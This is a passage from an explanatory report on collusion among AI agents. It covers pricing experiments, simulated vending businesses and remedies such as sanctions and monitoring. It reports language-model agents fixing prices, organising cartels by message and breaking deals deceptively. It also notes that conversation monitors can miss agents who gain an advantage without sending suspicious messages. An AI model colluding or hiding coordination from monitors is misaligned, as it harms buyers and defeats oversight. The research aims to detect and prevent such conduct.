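The left-hand column is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, 11 or more of the 19 would show an increase about one time in three, and 15 or more about one time in a hundred. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one private message from the uninstructed version, an agent only proposes dividing up the tasks to avoid duplicated work.

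The agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. Across the models, ratings of the conversations correlated weakly and negatively with the pair's advantage. The researchers found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often chose actions that didn't carry out the plan. In other cases, the pair gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. An owner who monitored only the conversations could therefore accuse harmless agents and miss harmful ones.

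In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources could usually favour themselves while the team's overall result stayed close to normal. Pairs of ordinary department agents were less successful. When the researchers told pairs to damage the team even at their own expense, those with the resource agent did so. This counts as collusion in *Colosseum*, but not under the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, because the colluders lost too.

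### The value judgement in "undesirable"

Whether the two shops are colluding depends on whose interests count. One could therefore object that the word "undesirable" in the broad definition brings a value judgement into a technical classification.

But removing the judgement creates a worse problem. Weak collusion is defined only by payoffs, so it doesn't distinguish the shops that share a delivery van from shops that fix prices. To separate them, an analyst has to decide whose losses matter and what the agents should have done instead. Someone also has to choose a baseline behaviour before the definition can be applied.

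A better reply is to state the value judgement before looking at the agents' behaviour. *Colosseum* specifies the team's intended objective in advance, so anyone can calculate how far a group's actions caused the team to fall short of it. Choosing the objective still requires a value judgement, but the shortfall can then be measured without making another.

The operator's objective isn't always the right standard for judging collusion. Suppose a company tells its agents to conceal a dangerous fault in a product, and two of them work together to report it to the safety regulator. By the operator's standard they have colluded, because they coordinated against its wishes and interests, but their cooperation served the customers who would have bought the product.

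## Collusion between pricing agents

Two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its price too. For example, a kettle shop that drops its price from 30 to 26 raises its profit from 500 to 720, but once its rival matches the new price, each shop earns only 360.

This works without either shop threatening the other. Once one charges 26, the other sells nothing at 30, so its best response is to match the cut. A shop considering undercutting can foresee this, so it has to weigh one very profitable round against many rounds of low profit.

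### How much the future has to matter

Let *δ* be the value a seller puts on profit in the next round, as a fraction of the same profit now. Call each seller's profit *π*ˢ when they share the market at the high price, *π*ᴰ in the round when it deviates by undercutting, and *π*ᴾ in each round of punishment afterwards. Holding the high price forever is worth

*π*ˢ + *δπ*ˢ + *δ*²*π*ˢ + … = *π*ˢ / (1 − *δ*)

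Undercutting once and then facing low prices forever is worth

*π*ᴰ + *δπ*ᴾ / (1 − *δ*)

The first is at least as large as the second if *π*ˢ ≥ (1 − *δ*)*π*ᴰ + *δπ*ᴾ, which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (*π*ᴰ − *π*ˢ) / (*π*ᴰ − *π*ᴾ)

For the kettle shops, this is (720 − 500) / (720 − 360), or about 0.61, the threshold given earlier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for two sellers and proves that it rises with the price the sellers try to hold.

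A temporary punishment can also deter undercutting. If the shops return to 30 after two rounds at 26, the shop that undercut gains 220 and then loses 140 in each of those two rounds, which is enough to deter it if *δ* is at least 0.85. Sellers also have to notice a cut before they can punish it. If the kettle shops noticed only half of all cuts, the threshold for permanent punishment would rise from 0.61 to 0.76, according to a second formula by Keppo and colleagues.

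With identical goods, the threshold depends only on the number of sellers. Suppose *n* sellers split a monopoly profit of 1 equally. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of it, and the price war that follows leaves every seller with zero profit. The threshold is then (1 − 1/*n*) / (1 − 0) = 1 − 1/*n*, which is 1/2 with two sellers, 2/3 with three and 4/5 with five.

Software that frequently changes prices can easily meet these thresholds. A firm that discounts future profit by 10 per cent a year and reprices daily values tomorrow's profit at about 99.97 per cent of today's. This condition alone would allow even a thousand such sellers to hold a monopoly price.

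The condition shows only that high prices can last. Charging 26 in every round is also an equilibrium for the kettle shops, however patient they are. Which equilibrium they reach depends on how they learn and what they can see, and researchers have had to study this by experiment.

### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

The best-known early experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020). Two programs set prices by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with a value for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous round. After each round, it moved the entry for the price it had just charged towards the profit it had earned plus the discount factor *δ* times the highest value available in the next round. It usually charged the price with the highest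 value but sometimes tried a random one, less often over time.

The pricing programs had no information about collusion and couldn't communicate, yet they settled on supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the equilibrium of a one-shot game. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), this looked like collusion because the programs punished a price cut and then returned to the high price.

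Few shops could have used such a program, because training took too long. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the training, they followed Calvano and colleagues in stopping only after each program's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Those rounds alone would take more than eleven years for a shop that reprices every hour. Competitors can also exploit these programs, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

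Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied petrol stations in Germany after pricing software became widely available there. In the 2020 version of their study, margins in local markets with two stations rose by 28 per cent when both adopted the software, but did not change when only one did. A margin is the price minus the wholesale cost, so the percentage rise in the pump price is much smaller. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for 1.40 euros, a 28 per cent rise in its margin adds about 2 cents to the price.

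The difference between one adopter and two is the most informative result, because a station that adopted the software alone should also have gained if the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. But the researchers had price data and no list of which stations used which software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. The study therefore can't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, followed a simple rule such as matching the station across the road, or did something else. Lee also cites work by Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some can reprice faster than others, so automation may raise prices without learned collusion.

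### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without long training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent sells a slightly different version of a product that costs 1 dollar to supply, so an agent that charges more than its rival loses some of its customers but not all. The competitive price is 1.47 dollars, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 1.92 dollars.

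Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The researchers didn't give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a program. They told it to maximise long-run profit and ended the instructions in one of two ways. In the "profit" version, they added that it should avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the "undercutting" version, they added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

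Both versions of the instructions led to supracompetitive prices in 21 runs each. With the undercutting version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With the profit version, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the pair's total profit came close to the monopoly level. When asked, the agents given the profit version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from what the instructions emphasised.

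Telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit hardly changed the result, although the repeated-game condition suggests that impatience makes high prices harder to maintain. In February 2026, after two years of progress in language models, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with the profit version. It still set high prices, averaging 1.79.

### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues used the same demand formula to test whether high prices survive with more sellers or with sellers that are less alike. Their agents ran on a small open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to value the next round at 95 per cent of the current one, and "myopic" agents to ignore the future. They ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for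 100 rounds.

Two patient agents settled on a price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price, while two myopic agents settled on the competitive price. When a patient agent was paired with a myopic one, prices settled 10 per cent above the competitive price. When one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, prices settled 7 per cent above it.

Prices stayed closer to the competitive level when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program. These pairs never settled in 1,000 rounds, and at the end their lowest price averaged 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent if it was still learning. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the program kept jumping between prices, and the model eventually followed it to lower ones. A difference in size between two language models mattered much less. When a 32-billion-parameter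 model faced a 14-billion-parameter one, prices still ended 21 per cent above the competitive level, though they took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model set a steady price early on and the smaller one learned to follow it.

Keppo and colleagues report that prices rose by 36 per cent with three patient agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. They measured all these rises against the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee gives 1.33 for four sellers, and the same formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five. Against these figures, the rises are larger:

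| Sellers | Average price | Rise over the two-seller competitive price | Rise over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

(The five agents never settled, so their figure is the average of the lowest price in the last round.)

The three agents charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge, although they may have settled on 2.00 only because it is a round number. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

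The agents' written reasons suggest that larger groups do worse because their members find it harder to predict one another. With three sellers, the agents wrote about matching the others' prices, and with five, about the danger of being undercut. Lack of patience doesn't explain the difference. In the four-seller market, Lee calculates that a seller earns 0.20 per potential customer at the monopoly price, 0.34 if it alone cuts to 1.50, and 0.08 at the competitive price. Resisting that cut therefore requires a *δ* of at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, and these agents had a *δ* of 0.95.

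Lee's own experiment makes it harder to rely on either the number of sellers or a variety of models to prevent collusion. He put four inexpensive models from different companies into four-seller markets, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination, and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 per cent, and four of a DeepSeek model 24 per cent. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost too many customers.

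On average, markets that mixed two or more models were no less collusive than markets with one. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from how their members behaved in single-model markets, and those that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Mixing clearly reduced collusion only when all four models competed. The evidence from Keppo and colleagues that diversity protects buyers therefore applies better to markets whose agents differ in type of algorithm, patience or data than to markets that mix brands of language model.

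### What the agent gets to see

The agents in these experiments all chose a price in every round after seeing a detailed history. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the result depends on this setup. In its main market, the sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest one gets every customer. The goods cost the sellers 0.10, and nobody will pay more than 0.36.

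Gemini 3 Flash set prices in two different deployments. In the first, it saw the full record of past rounds, including the rival's prices, and chose a price each round. In the second, it saw only a summary of how its own prices had performed. Every 25 rounds, it assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and a program drew its prices using those probabilities until the next decision.

The two deployments used the same model and gave agents the same incentive to undercut. In the first, pairs of agents kept prices high, and buyers received 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. In the second, prices fell almost to cost and buyers received 95 per cent.

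To find out which change mattered, the researchers altered the first deployment one feature at a time in the market with slightly different products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each cut the price rise roughly in half. Each variation had only five runs, and results varied widely when the agents had less information, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

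Prices can stay high even when one agent cannot see its rival's prices. In one run with identical goods, one agent had the full record and the other saw only a summary of its own results. The first agent repeatedly returned to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The lowest price in the market averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, far above the competitive range of 0.10 to about 0.13. When the second agent could also see its rival's prices, the average was 0.356, almost the maximum.

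Bichler and colleagues also ran one market with three agents of the first type and one with four. The three agents repeatedly undercut one another and then raised their prices again, while the four held the maximum price from round 74 on. One run of each market is too little to overturn the finding that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, but the results show that it has exceptions.

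A firm may adopt a language model even if it doesn't expect prices to rise, because the model can win profit from its rivals. Against four standard learning algorithms, agents in the second deployment took 71 to 72 per cent of the sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting rivals that were slower to adapt. But if every firm adopts a language model for this reason, the models will face each other, and prices will depend on how the firms have set them up.

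### Collusion, poor learning or prompt design

An agent may keep its price high because it expects retaliation, because it has never learned that a cut would be profitable, or because its instructions discourage price cuts. Only the first reason fits the repeated-game explanation.

The strongest evidence of collusion is that Calvano and colleagues' programs punished a price cut and then restored the high price. Fish and colleagues tested whether trying to avoid a price war affects the prices language models set. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and recorded the price it chose next. This raised prices by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

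So the fear does affect prices, but 4 cents is a small part of the gap between 1.47 and the prices the agents reached. The researchers deleted the agent's other notes at the same time, which may have contributed to the change. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although agents can avoid one without using the term.

Fish and colleagues also found that agents lowered their prices after a rival did, which they describe as consistent with reward and punishment. The response was weak, since with the profit version of the instructions, an agent charged only about 1 cent less after its rival's price had been 10 cents lower. Because agents also tend to stay near their own last price, a lasting 10-cent cut by one agent would eventually lower the other's price by about 2 cents.

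A response of that size can't keep prices high by itself. At 1.80 each, the sellers earn 32.7 per 100 potential customers. If one cuts to 1.70 and the other ends up at 1.78, the first earns 34.5, so the cut is profitable even after the rival has fully responded. The agents may punish large cuts more severely than average. If they don't, they kept their prices high because they expected stronger retaliation than their rivals' behaviour justified.

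That second possibility is close to what critics say about Q-learning. Lee summarises studies by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which collusive-looking prices arise because the programs explore too little. A program that tried a lower price early on, when its rival was charging very little, may have recorded a poor result and never tried that price again. Asker and colleagues found that prices also depend on whether an algorithm learns only from the price it charged or also from prices it could have charged.

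Bichler and colleagues show that prices can be high without any strategy of punishment. They let seven standard algorithms play each other for ten million rounds. Most pairs reached competitive prices, but two copies of an algorithm called UCB kept prices near the maximum. UCB estimates what each price earns and favours prices it has tried less often, but it has no rule for responding to a rival's price cut.

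Some language models also price so badly that "collusion" doesn't describe their behavior well. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their main test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price each earns about 24 per 100 potential customers, barely more than the 22 it would earn from competing and far less than the 34 available to a monopolist. Two myopic agents charged 1.05, just above cost. They would have earned about ten times as much by charging 1.47.

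The evidence for prompt design comes from comparing the two versions of the instructions. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The average price was above the competitive level with the profit version and below it with the undercutting version, so changing a few words determined whether buyers paid too much. Work by Bichler and colleagues extends this point to the information an agent receives.

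For language models, there is stronger evidence that instructions and information change prices than that punishment keeps prices high. The results from Lee's mixed markets are consistent with this. Once the market had settled, Gemini, which tended to raise prices, responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. It earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below it. Sellers that tolerate being undercut can still keep prices high for everyone, provided the others undercut only a little.

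Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and they don't claim that the high prices they observed are equilibria. Such prices can be weakly collusive whatever their cause, but they may not be strongly collusive. A researcher could test whether a particular agent's high prices are strongly collusive by forcing its rival to cut the price mid-run, by different amounts, and measuring how much the agent lowers its own price and for how long.

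### Cartels in simulated businesses

In the pricing experiments, agents could communicate only through prices. Agents have more freedom in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, in which each agent runs a vending-machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, an agent manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a simulated year. In a competitive version, several agents have machines at the same location.

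Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there, Futurism reports. It recruited its rivals by message, and according to Inc. they ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A later model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to propose collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

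Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test, published in the summer of 2026, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to a news report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

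The price cut shows why an agreement between sellers still depends on the repeated-game condition. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up 1 cent of a 65-cent margin. With three sellers, it could almost triple its sales if the drinks were identical and every customer chose the cheapest. In that case, only the prospect of losing later profits would have made the agreement worth keeping.

Models also differ in why they refuse to collude. Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to raise prices with a competitor because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Andon Labs, in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, attributes the newer model's restraint to fear of consequences. If that is right, Opus 4.8 might collude where it expects no penalty.

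These simulations have few runs, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently with real customers. But they show that current models can organise a cartel on their own initiative when they can communicate. The pricing experiments did not let agents communicate, so they may understate the risk for agents that can send email.

### What competition law covers

Under competition law in the United States and the European Union, collusion is illegal only if it involves contact or an understanding between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. Under either law, a firm may generally watch its competitors' prices and adapt to them on its own.

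Using software doesn't change a firm's responsibility for an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as controlled by the firm that uses it, so the firm can't escape liability by blaming the program. Similarly, US Justice Department official Daniel Glad said "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

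Authorities can also act against data sharing. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, concerned the use of competitors' non-public information. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal access to data as support for the theory behind that case. But their agents used past prices that any rival could have observed, and a rule about confidential data wouldn't stop companies from using such prices.

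If the vending-machine companies had been real, their emails about a minimum price would have been evidence of an agreement, even though GPT-5.6 Sol broke it immediately. Two agents that reach the monopoly price without communicating leave no such evidence. Their owners may not know about the collusion, and asking the model may not reveal it. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would help sellers collude, as they imagined a merchant might, and it said it wouldn't.

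Extending the law to such cases would require deciding whom to hold responsible. Lee points out that the seller that raises the price may not be the one that profits. In his markets, a rule against being the first to raise the price would have penalised the Gemini agents, even though the DeepSeek agents that priced just below them earned more.

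## Why the remedy for one failure can cause another

Someone trying to stop two pricing agents from colluding may limit their communication, but engineers usually want agents to communicate more when they keep getting in each other's way. When the same agents do several jobs, a remedy that works for one job can do harm in another.

### One pair of agents, three jobs

Suppose a logistics firm has two agents that each send six trucks to the same loading dock, which can load six trucks an hour. Both send their trucks at seven o'clock, so six trucks wait an hour. The agents share the goal of getting all twelve trucks on the road early, so this is miscoordination. A shared calendar or a rule that one agent's trucks always go first would solve it. Neither agent needs a penalty to follow the rule.

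The trucks then drive to the port on a road that a rival firm also uses. Suppose sending a truck at rush hour instead of later saves its own firm 20 euros but lengthens the queue, which costs each firm 12. The firm that sends the truck gains 8 euros and its rival loses 12. If each firm has ten trucks, both firms' agents send all ten at rush hour, and each firm ends up 40 euros worse off than if all the trucks had left later. This is conflict, and a calendar wouldn't prevent it, because each agent gains by sending its trucks at rush hour even if it knows the other's schedule. A contract that made each firm pay its rival 12 euros for every truck it sent at rush hour would help, because sending one would then lose the firm 4 euros.

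The firms also use these agents to quote freight prices. A customer will pay up to 600 euros to move a load that costs either firm 400. If the agents compete, the price falls towards 400. But the agents already have a channel for exchanging schedules and a contract for paying each other, so they could collude by agreeing to quote 600 and compensating each other for lost loads. The firms could prevent this by using separate pricing agents with no access to the channel, and a regulator could fine firms that coordinate prices anyway.

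The schedules can raise prices even without an agreement. If an agent sees that its rival has no trucks free on Tuesday, it can quote 600 for that day because the rival can't undercut it. A neutral road operator could prevent this by taking bookings privately and telling each firm only its own departure times.

A designer who knows the agents' objectives can tell that a calendar is enough at the dock but not on the road. Objectives alone don't distinguish the road from the freight market, where the firms' interests are also partly shared. To tell those two apart, the designer has to know who else is affected and what other dealings the agents have with each other.

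### How each remedy affects the other failures

| Remedy | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and shared protocols | Helps agents combine what they know | Helps agents agree on limits | Helps sellers agree on prices |
| Similar agents | Makes shared conventions more likely | Makes clashing ideas of fairness less likely | May help sellers predict each other |
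| Enforceable agreements | Rarely needed | Make promises credible, but also threats | Can hold a cartel together |
| Monitoring that all agents can see | Shows who is doing what | Exposes overuse | Exposes price cuts, so sellers can punish them |
| Separation | Leaves agents without information they need | Prevents negotiation | Makes agreements harder |
| Diversity | Can produce clashing conventions | Can produce clashing ideas of fairness | May help, but the evidence is mixed |
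| Penalties | Have little effect on honest mistakes | Help if they exceed the gain from selfishness | Help, but can also punish a useful division of work |

Monitoring can help people protect a shared resource, but it can also help sellers collude. Farmers can tell who is draining the aquifer if they can see each other's water meters, and sellers who can see each other's prices can likewise spot undercutting, which makes it easier to keep prices high. A regulator can reduce the risk of collusion by collecting price data without showing it to the sellers.

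### Communication can help a team or a cartel

Most of the collaboration tax came from poor conversation between agents with a common goal, and GovSim's agents overused their resource more when they couldn't talk. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested how communication affects a market. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds, each trading at most one lot per round. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. The sellers could send each other a message every round in ten sessions, but not in another ten.

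With messages, the sellers' reasoning showed more signs of coordination, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and became more alike. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. But the average sale price was only slightly higher with messages, at $90.52 compared with $87.71. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613, although profits varied so much that this difference may be due to chance.

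Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot suggests that sellers with messages sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots, and sellers without them about 80. Each unsold lot costs a buyer and a seller a combined 20 dollars. Cooperation among the sellers thus seems to have caused conflict with the buyers, since both sides missed deals that would have benefited them.

A designer can restrict what agents send each other without cutting off communication entirely. The road agents only need to send truck numbers and departure times, so a form with those two fields would serve them as well as email and leave less room for discussing prices. Agents could still use the numbers as signals about prices.

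### Similar agents can predict each other

Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. That would help two robots pass each other in a corridor, but it might also help two sellers collude. Mixing different agents is therefore a possible defence against collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that prices stayed close to the competitive level when a language model faced a different type of algorithm.

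Mixing brands of language model is less reliable. When Agrawal and colleagues put three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers in one market, lots sold for an average of 89.37, compared with 91.44 in an all-GPT-4.1 market and 88.63 in an all-Claude one. The mixed group also had the highest average profit, though the differences were again small compared with the variation between sessions.

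Diversity can also do harm where cooperation is wanted, as it did for the two driving models trained on different national rules. A firm that mixes models to make collusion harder should therefore give them a common convention for the tasks they share.

### The same contract can save a resource or fix a price

Contracts are one of the best-supported remedies for conflict, and language-model agents may soon write their own. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes agents that negotiate and sign contracts in forms ranging from ordinary language to more formal ones. It takes the view that agents should cooperate only when they all benefit. This condition protects the agents that sign a contract but not outsiders whom the contract harms.

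*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) proposes that agents commit to passing some of their rewards to each other. Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives the other 45 per cent of whatever it earns. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 2.75 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 by defecting and 2.25 by cooperating. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

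If the two kettle shops sign the same contract, a shop that undercuts the other keeps 55 per cent of 720, or 396, which is less than the 500 it gets by leaving its price at 30. High prices are now an equilibrium even if the shops set prices only once, so the shops no longer need patience or the threat of a price war to sustain them.

A court that knew the purpose of the shops' contract would refuse to enforce it. But an agreement written as a program can run without a court, which removes this safeguard. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that better cooperation between agents could harm those outside the group, such as people less able to use the technology.

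Commitments can also be dangerous for those who make them. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues use it as an example of a commitment that makes retaliation credible but leaves little chance to stop a launch after a false alarm.

One proposed remedy is to rely more on reputation, which agents could build if each had a unique identifier. An agent can also gain a reputation for carrying out threats, but only if it accepts the harm this does to itself and escapes punishment afterwards. The remedy works only if agents cannot discard their identities. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes identity checks as an impractical defence against collusion, because agents are more susceptible than people to Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses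 as many.

### Published rules and sanctions

Two experiments from 2026 compared ways of reducing collusion. In one, reported in *Institutional AI* in January, two language models ran rival firms that each made two products. The firms chose quantities instead of prices (Cournot competition), and each product's price fell as its total output rose. The agents couldn't message each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one product to its rival.

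The experiment repeats an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can earn more by dividing the market. The price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units the firms make of it in total. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. In the one-round equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444. If each firm instead made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price would rise to 70 and each would earn 1,800.

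The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the firms pursued profit. In another, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, a program watched for signs of collusion, such as high concentration or simultaneous changes in output, and applied published sanctions. The sanctions began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, and ended with temporary exclusion from the market. A firm that changed its behaviour could earn credits that reduced its fines. The agents received a notice of their status every round, but the program never altered their decisions.

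Collusion doesn't pay if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

where *p* is the probability of a sanction, *S* is what the sanction costs the firm, and Δ*π* is its extra profit from collusion. In the example, Δ*π* is about 356. A fine of 35 per cent of 1,800 is 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 56 per cent of the rounds in which it colludes. For a fine of 100 per cent, that figure falls to 20 per cent.

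The researchers ran each condition 90 times, with three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's output in one firm exceeded their equilibrium levels.

| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
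| Ban in the instructions | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Published rules and sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairs. The ban had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it than without (3.60 against 2.93). Mixing models didn't help either. Without rules, mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and identical pairs 2.98.

This is good evidence that sanctions changed the agents' behaviour, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited. The program that imposed sanctions and the final score both used measures of specialisation and concentration, so agents could improve their score just by spreading their production. The firms' total profit fell by 16 per cent, but fines may explain part of the fall.

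The score can also be high when prices are low. The agents in the earlier experiment often settled on a split of about 80 units to 5. With the demand described above, that split gives a price of 57.5, which is below the equilibrium price. Yet so much specialisation would count as severe collusion. Specialisation can also save money, because each firm makes one of the products more cheaply. A penalty that pushes firms to make both may raise their costs by 10 for every unit they shift to the product that is more expensive for them to make.

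### A warning, damages and a new competitor

Garra tested three other remedies in September 2026, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the two-seller pricing market from the experiments by Fish and colleagues. The researcher measured prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds with a collusion index:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. These are the results with the "profit" version of the instructions, which produced the highest prices:

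| Condition | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages for high prices | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew with the size of a firm's overcharge and with the chance of detection, which rose with the average price. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only their profit after the deduction. Their plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so the remedy apparently worked by making high prices less profitable. However, the damages formula uses the competitive and monopoly prices. Garra could calculate these because the experiment has a known demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate them.

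The third seller drew its prices at random from around 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. With three sellers, the competitive price is about 1.38, and the two agents priced below even that. Part of this effect is ordinary competition, since a new seller takes customers whether or not the others were colluding. Garra also points out that prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily a good target for regulation.

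Garra calls the estimates exploratory because they come from one model and only seven runs per condition. But in both experiments, changing what agents earn worked better than telling them not to collude. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar weakness in warnings. When they told sellers that a monitor was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licence, the average sale price fell from 90.52 to 86.24. When a message from the chief executive also threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the price rose to 96.16, almost the same as when sellers received that message without monitoring.

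Adding a competitor would be the wrong remedy for overuse of a shared resource. If a sixth agent joined the five on the fishing lake, each agent's sustainable catch would fall from 10 tons a month to 8.3, and the group would have one more member to persuade.

### Will more capable agents fail less?

Hammond and colleagues' view that miscoordination will fade as AI improves, while conflict and collusion may get worse, rests on three premises:

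1. Agents with the same goal fail mainly because they communicate poorly or misjudge each other, and better models will do both better.
2. Where agents' goals work against the outcome we want, better models will pursue those goals more effectively.
3. The agents' goals, the rules they work under and the jobs they do will stay much the same.

The evidence on whether stronger models miscoordinate less is mixed. In the collaboration-tax experiments, working in pairs hurt the weakest models far more than it hurt GPT-5. But pairs of the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 still did far worse on shared code than a single agent given both requests, and groups based on o3 shared information less well than groups based on the weaker o3-mini. The third premise is also doubtful here. People tend to give better agents harder jobs, so miscoordination could become rarer on any given task and still be just as common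 in use.

The effect of greater capability on conflict depends largely on whether restraint serves an agent's own interest. More capable agents should be more likely to free-ride on the shared fraud filter, but less likely to empty a lake of fish that could feed them all year.

Agents that bargain with each other have incentives to hide what they know. This is a reason to expect some deals to keep failing as AI improves, but not a reason to expect failures to become more frequent. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could also reduce conflict by monitoring agreements or acting as mediators.

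Models with similar capabilities can differ in how often they cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents with similar capabilities at the start played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time.

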